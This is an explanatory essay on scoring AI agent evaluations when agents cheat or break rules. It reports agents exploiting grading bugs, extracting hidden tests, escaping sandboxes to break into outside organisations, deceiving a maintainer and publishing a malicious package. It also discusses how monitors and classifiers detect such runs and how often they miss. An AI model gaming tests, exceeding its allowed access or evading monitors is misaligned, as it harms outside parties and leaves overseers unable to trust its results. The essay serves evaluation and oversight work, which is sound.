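AISI's agents were supposed to be online, so a successful connection was not evidence of wrongdoing. A person or program had to judge what the agents did there. Creating an account on a public website may be harmless, but creating several to deceive a maintainer is not, and a list of permitted addresses would either allow both or block both. Testing the sandbox's boundary wouldn't have helped either, because the boundary was working as AISI had designed it.

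For most of the delay in Anthropic's and AISI's cases, nobody was reading the logs that contained the evidence. Once AISI had an alert, it started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped the runs in less than an hour. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Unread logs are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's case, because staff had read the relevant records on 27 June and still let the run continue. They were dealing with misuse of a package service in a single evaluation, and may have thought an attack on another company was unlikely.

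The logs were much more useful after the attacks. OpenAI could disable the accounts its agents had created and tell the developer of the package service about the flaws. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Two of the organisations that Claude had broken into learned of it only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

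## What should an evaluator do with a flagged run?

Once an evaluator knows what an agent did, they still have to decide how to count the run. Suppose a reviewer confirms that the bicycle agent downloaded the true counts for ten stations and copied them into its forecast. The grader has already recorded a pass, with an error of 9.6. The evaluator can accept the pass, change it to a failure, discard the run, or repeat the task with the download blocked. They can also report the pass and the rule-breaking separately, as Thaman does in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

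The evaluator can keep the grade if the sandbox refused the download and the agent reached 9.6 with its own repair routine, because the forecast is still the agent's work. The report should mention the attempt, but marking the run as a failure would make the score measure obedience as well as forecasting skill.

### What each treatment measures

| Treatment | Question it answers | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
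| Count as a failure | How often does the agent solve tasks within the rules? | Understates ability, because the agent might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Discard | How well does the agent do when it follows the rules? | Overstates ability if the agent mostly breaks rules on hard tasks |
| Accept | How often does the agent pass by any route open to it? | Overstates ability wherever the route is closed |
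| Rerun with the route closed | How often would the agent pass without the shortcut? | Overstates ability if only flagged runs get a second attempt |
| Report separately | How often does the agent pass, break the rules, or do both? | Adds none, but gives no single score for a ranking |

Repeating only the flagged runs can inflate the pass rate. Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly half the time and takes a shortcut whenever it gets stuck. In 100 runs, it solves the task 50 times and cheats 50 times. If the evaluator blocks the shortcut and repeats only the 50 flagged runs, about 25 will pass, bringing the total pass rate to about 75%. Repeating all 100 runs would give a rate close to the true 50%.

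On an ordinary benchmark, the way an evaluator treats flagged runs can change the score by at most the share of runs flagged. Let P be the share of all runs that passed without being flagged, and r the share that were flagged. Counting the flagged runs as failures gives a score of P, and discarding them gives P / (1 − r). Accepting or rerunning them adds at most r to P, so all of these scores lie between P and P + r. If an evaluator flags 0.3% of runs, the choice can't move the score by more than 0.3 percentage points. This limit doesn't apply to measures that depend heavily on a few difficult tasks.

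### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is one of those measures. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon may therefore take much more or less than four hours to finish a four-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

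The prediction comes from a curve that falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. With a horizon of four hours and b = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

To place the curve, METR needs some tasks that the agent can solve and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

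When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

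| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate of 11.3 hours depends on which runs METR identified as cheating, and on the assumption that the model would have failed all of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs avoids that assumption but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Many curves then fit the remaining results, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success removes many of the failures METR needs to fit the curve, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

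The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the gap of 4.6 doublings between the two estimates equals about 32 months of progress. The choice of treatment also changes the model's ranking. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

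METR had to rely partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own measurement contributed less to it than usual.

Harder tasks would solve only part of the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer. These tasks should help place the curve for a model that solves the older ones honestly, but if a model also cheats on the new tasks, METR will still have to decide how to count those runs.

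METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who reports a separate count of rule-breaking therefore also needs to report how well the detector works, or readers may mistake concealment for better behaviour.

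### When a shortcut is a real success

Some people would accept the 270 hours, at least in principle. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" objection. On this view, finding a route that the evaluator didn't foresee takes ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent reaches a result. Evaluators can test separately for dangerous behaviour.

The objection holds for some uses. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug will usually be glad if it finds the official fix online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the most a model can do in practice.

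In their reply, Kirgis and colleagues argue that the objection confuses evaluation with use. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so the evaluator has to ask whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment. The bicycle agent would not, because a city that buys a forecasting agent wants to know next month's demand, and those counts haven't been published yet.

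This is a convincing reason not to count copied answers as forecasting ability. It's a less convincing reason to discount success that relies on a shortcut that will still be available in use, because the agent may well keep succeeding that way. Kirgis and colleagues also want evaluators to treat agents that take dangerous steps differently from those that don't. That supports reporting the steps, but it doesn't show that the agent couldn't do the task.

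A shortcut can also be evidence of a different ability from the one under test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't solve their assigned tasks that way, but the intrusion was strong evidence that they could attack real systems. An evaluator who only marked those runs as failures would understate the hacking ability the agents had shown.

Testing with open internet access is appropriate when the agent will have the same access in use and what it finds will be just as useful there. Old benchmarks often fail the second condition, because people have published solutions to the test tasks but not to the problems that users will bring. With new tasks, an evaluator can keep the internet connection without exposing the agent to published answers. The evaluator also has to protect outsiders. When a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic wants to establish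 with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope.

### Settling the rules before the run

Evaluators can avoid many of these decisions by blocking a route before an agent uses it. CAISI found that agents in its tests had used the internet mostly to install packages. In cybersecurity tasks, they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that can help with code-breaking. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

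The stricter policy for coding makes sense because o3 had used a package installer to get the corrected code for a task. The cybersecurity policy leaves a similar gap, since a package can contain answer strings, as nyuctf did. CAISI also recommends deleting files that reveal solutions and protecting the files used in scoring. For coding tasks, it suggests hidden tests that check different values from the visible ones, so that a program that hard-codes the expected outputs will fail.

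The prompt should contain, in CAISI's words, "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce." CAISI's own prompts had been too lax on one benchmark and too strict on another. On Cybench, it hadn't told agents that they couldn't look up walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known software vulnerability, it had forbidden them to look up any further details, even though it considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher often would.

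The new CVE-Bench prompt allows agents to download and inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or exploit code for it. It also warns that achieving the required outcome another way, such as with a generic attack that crashes the server, will end the task and count as a failure. The clearer prompts reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewer models.

After its own incidents, Anthropic advised evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in these rules instead of "You do not have internet access." If someone has left the connection open, as happened in Anthropic's tests, the second sentence is false but the first still applies.

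Evaluators still have to check whether agents followed the rules. CAISI advises starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag, for example, every internet search, then using human checks to reduce the false alarms. It keeps the labels from those checks to test later versions of the detector. It also uses cases where its reviewer models disagree to find unclear rules.

When violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding them by hand and discarding the runs, which is reasonable because P and P / (1 − r) are almost equal when r is small. When violations are common, it suggests adding a reviewer model to the scoring system to mark them as failures automatically. The reviewer's mistakes then affect the score. If an agent passes 60% of its honest runs and the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of those passes, the agent's score drops by about 1.2 percentage points.

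CAISI also wants benchmark developers to specify what agents may use and which rules belong in the prompt. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline, and discovered the difference only by reading those evaluators' published transcripts. When people learned that SWE-bench agents could read later code in the version history, published transcripts also let outsiders assess how this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks if the evaluator needs to keep the rest secret.

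*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a centrally controlled contest. Organisers would keep the problems secret until the contest, and entrants would commit to a fixed version of their system beforehand. One harness would run every entry. Afterwards, the organisers would publish the tasks, the harness and the scoring code.

Under the example rules, entrants in one track can't use tools. In another, systems can retrieve documents only from the organisers' collection, through their proxy, with at most three tool calls and 30 seconds per problem. The harness logs every call. An agent could still try to get around these restrictions, but it would have no published solutions to look up, and the organisers could search the collection for answers in advance.

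Cruz and Aji offer the limit of three calls as an illustration. It might suit short questions, but coding agents often need dozens of calls. A fixed collection also can't measure how well an agent searches the live web. The proposal's rules for mistakes would be useful even in an ordinary evaluation. Organisers would announce in advance when they allow a retry and how they score a timeout. If they found a scoring bug, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission, so that they don't give only some a second chance.

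### Stopping a run as it happens

Reviewing a run afterwards can correct its score but can't undo what the agent did to someone else's system. Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. In August, it announced a classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations that checks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

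Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, but none of these cases led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. These checks covered past runs, and Anthropic hasn't published how often the new classifier misses an escape or wrongly stops a run.

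The rate of false alarms matters more for a monitor that ends runs than for one that reads them later. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tool calls, independently of one another. The share of honest 200-call runs that it would end is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

For 20-call runs, the share would be about 2%. The monitor would therefore lower scores most on long tasks, much as a tight tool-call budget does. If the evaluator reviewed the flags after the runs instead, the same false alarms would take some time to read, but the runs would be complete and the evaluator could keep their scores.

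An evaluator can wait to review a flagged run if the sandbox has no outside connection and the worst likely outcome is an inflated score. Waiting is not acceptable if the agent has hacking tools and might reach the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was online for only about an hour, so a review the next morning would have come too late.

An evaluator could reduce the harm from false alarms by holding the suspicious tool call, pausing the run's timer and asking a person to decide. This works only if someone is available and takes the alert seriously. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. It also expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

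The evaluator should give a run that a monitor has stopped its own label in the results. If the alarm was false, the evaluator should repeat the run. If the alarm was correct, the log contains an attempt to reach restricted data, but nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the task.

### A worked disclosure

Suppose the bicycle evaluator extends the forecasting test to 200 cities, with one withheld month for each and five runs per city. A useful disclosure might contain these invented entries:

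| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access policy | A proxy allows the package index and refuses all other destinations. The prompt permits package installation but forbids obtaining the withheld counts from any source. |
| Budget | 100 tool calls and two hours per run, both stated in the prompt. A limit stopped 70 of the 1,000 runs, and the grader scored the forecasts they had saved. |
| Detector | Fixed rules search commands and proxy records, a program compares forecasts with the true counts, and a reviewer model reads every transcript. |
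| Validation | People read all 120 flagged runs and confirmed 100. They also read 100 of the 880 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and found no attempts. |
| Attempted access | 100 runs (10%) |
| Successful access | 40 runs (4%), all through packages that contained the counts. The proxy refused the attempts in the other 60. |
| Passes | 540 of 900 runs without an attempt, 24 of 60 with only refused attempts, and 38 of 40 with successful access |
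| Score if successful access counts as failure | 564 / 1,000 = 56.4% |
| Score if those runs are discarded | 564 / 960 = 58.8% |
| Score if their results are accepted | 602 / 1,000 = 60.2% |
| Score after reruns with the route closed | 570 / 1,000 = 57.0% |

The 40 runs with successful access came from 20 cities. The evaluator removed the packages containing the counts and repeated all 100 runs for those cities, including the ones without a successful access. The agent passed 26 of the reruns. These replaced its 20 original honest passes in those cities, raising the total from 564 to 570.

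For a city that wants to predict future demand, 57.0% is the most relevant score. An evaluator who marked all 100 runs with an attempt as failures would report 54.0%, because the 24 passes in which every attempt was refused would no longer count. That figure might interest someone who won't use an agent that breaks rules, but it understates how well the agent forecasts.

Attempts that the detector missed could matter about as much as the choice of how to treat flagged runs. Finding no attempts in 100 unflagged runs means, at 95% confidence, that up to about 3% of the 880 unflagged runs, or 26 runs, could still contain one. If all 26 were unearned passes, the score of 57.0% would be 2.6 points too high. Reading another 200 unflagged runs would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If none contained an attempt, the possible error would fall to about 0.9 points.
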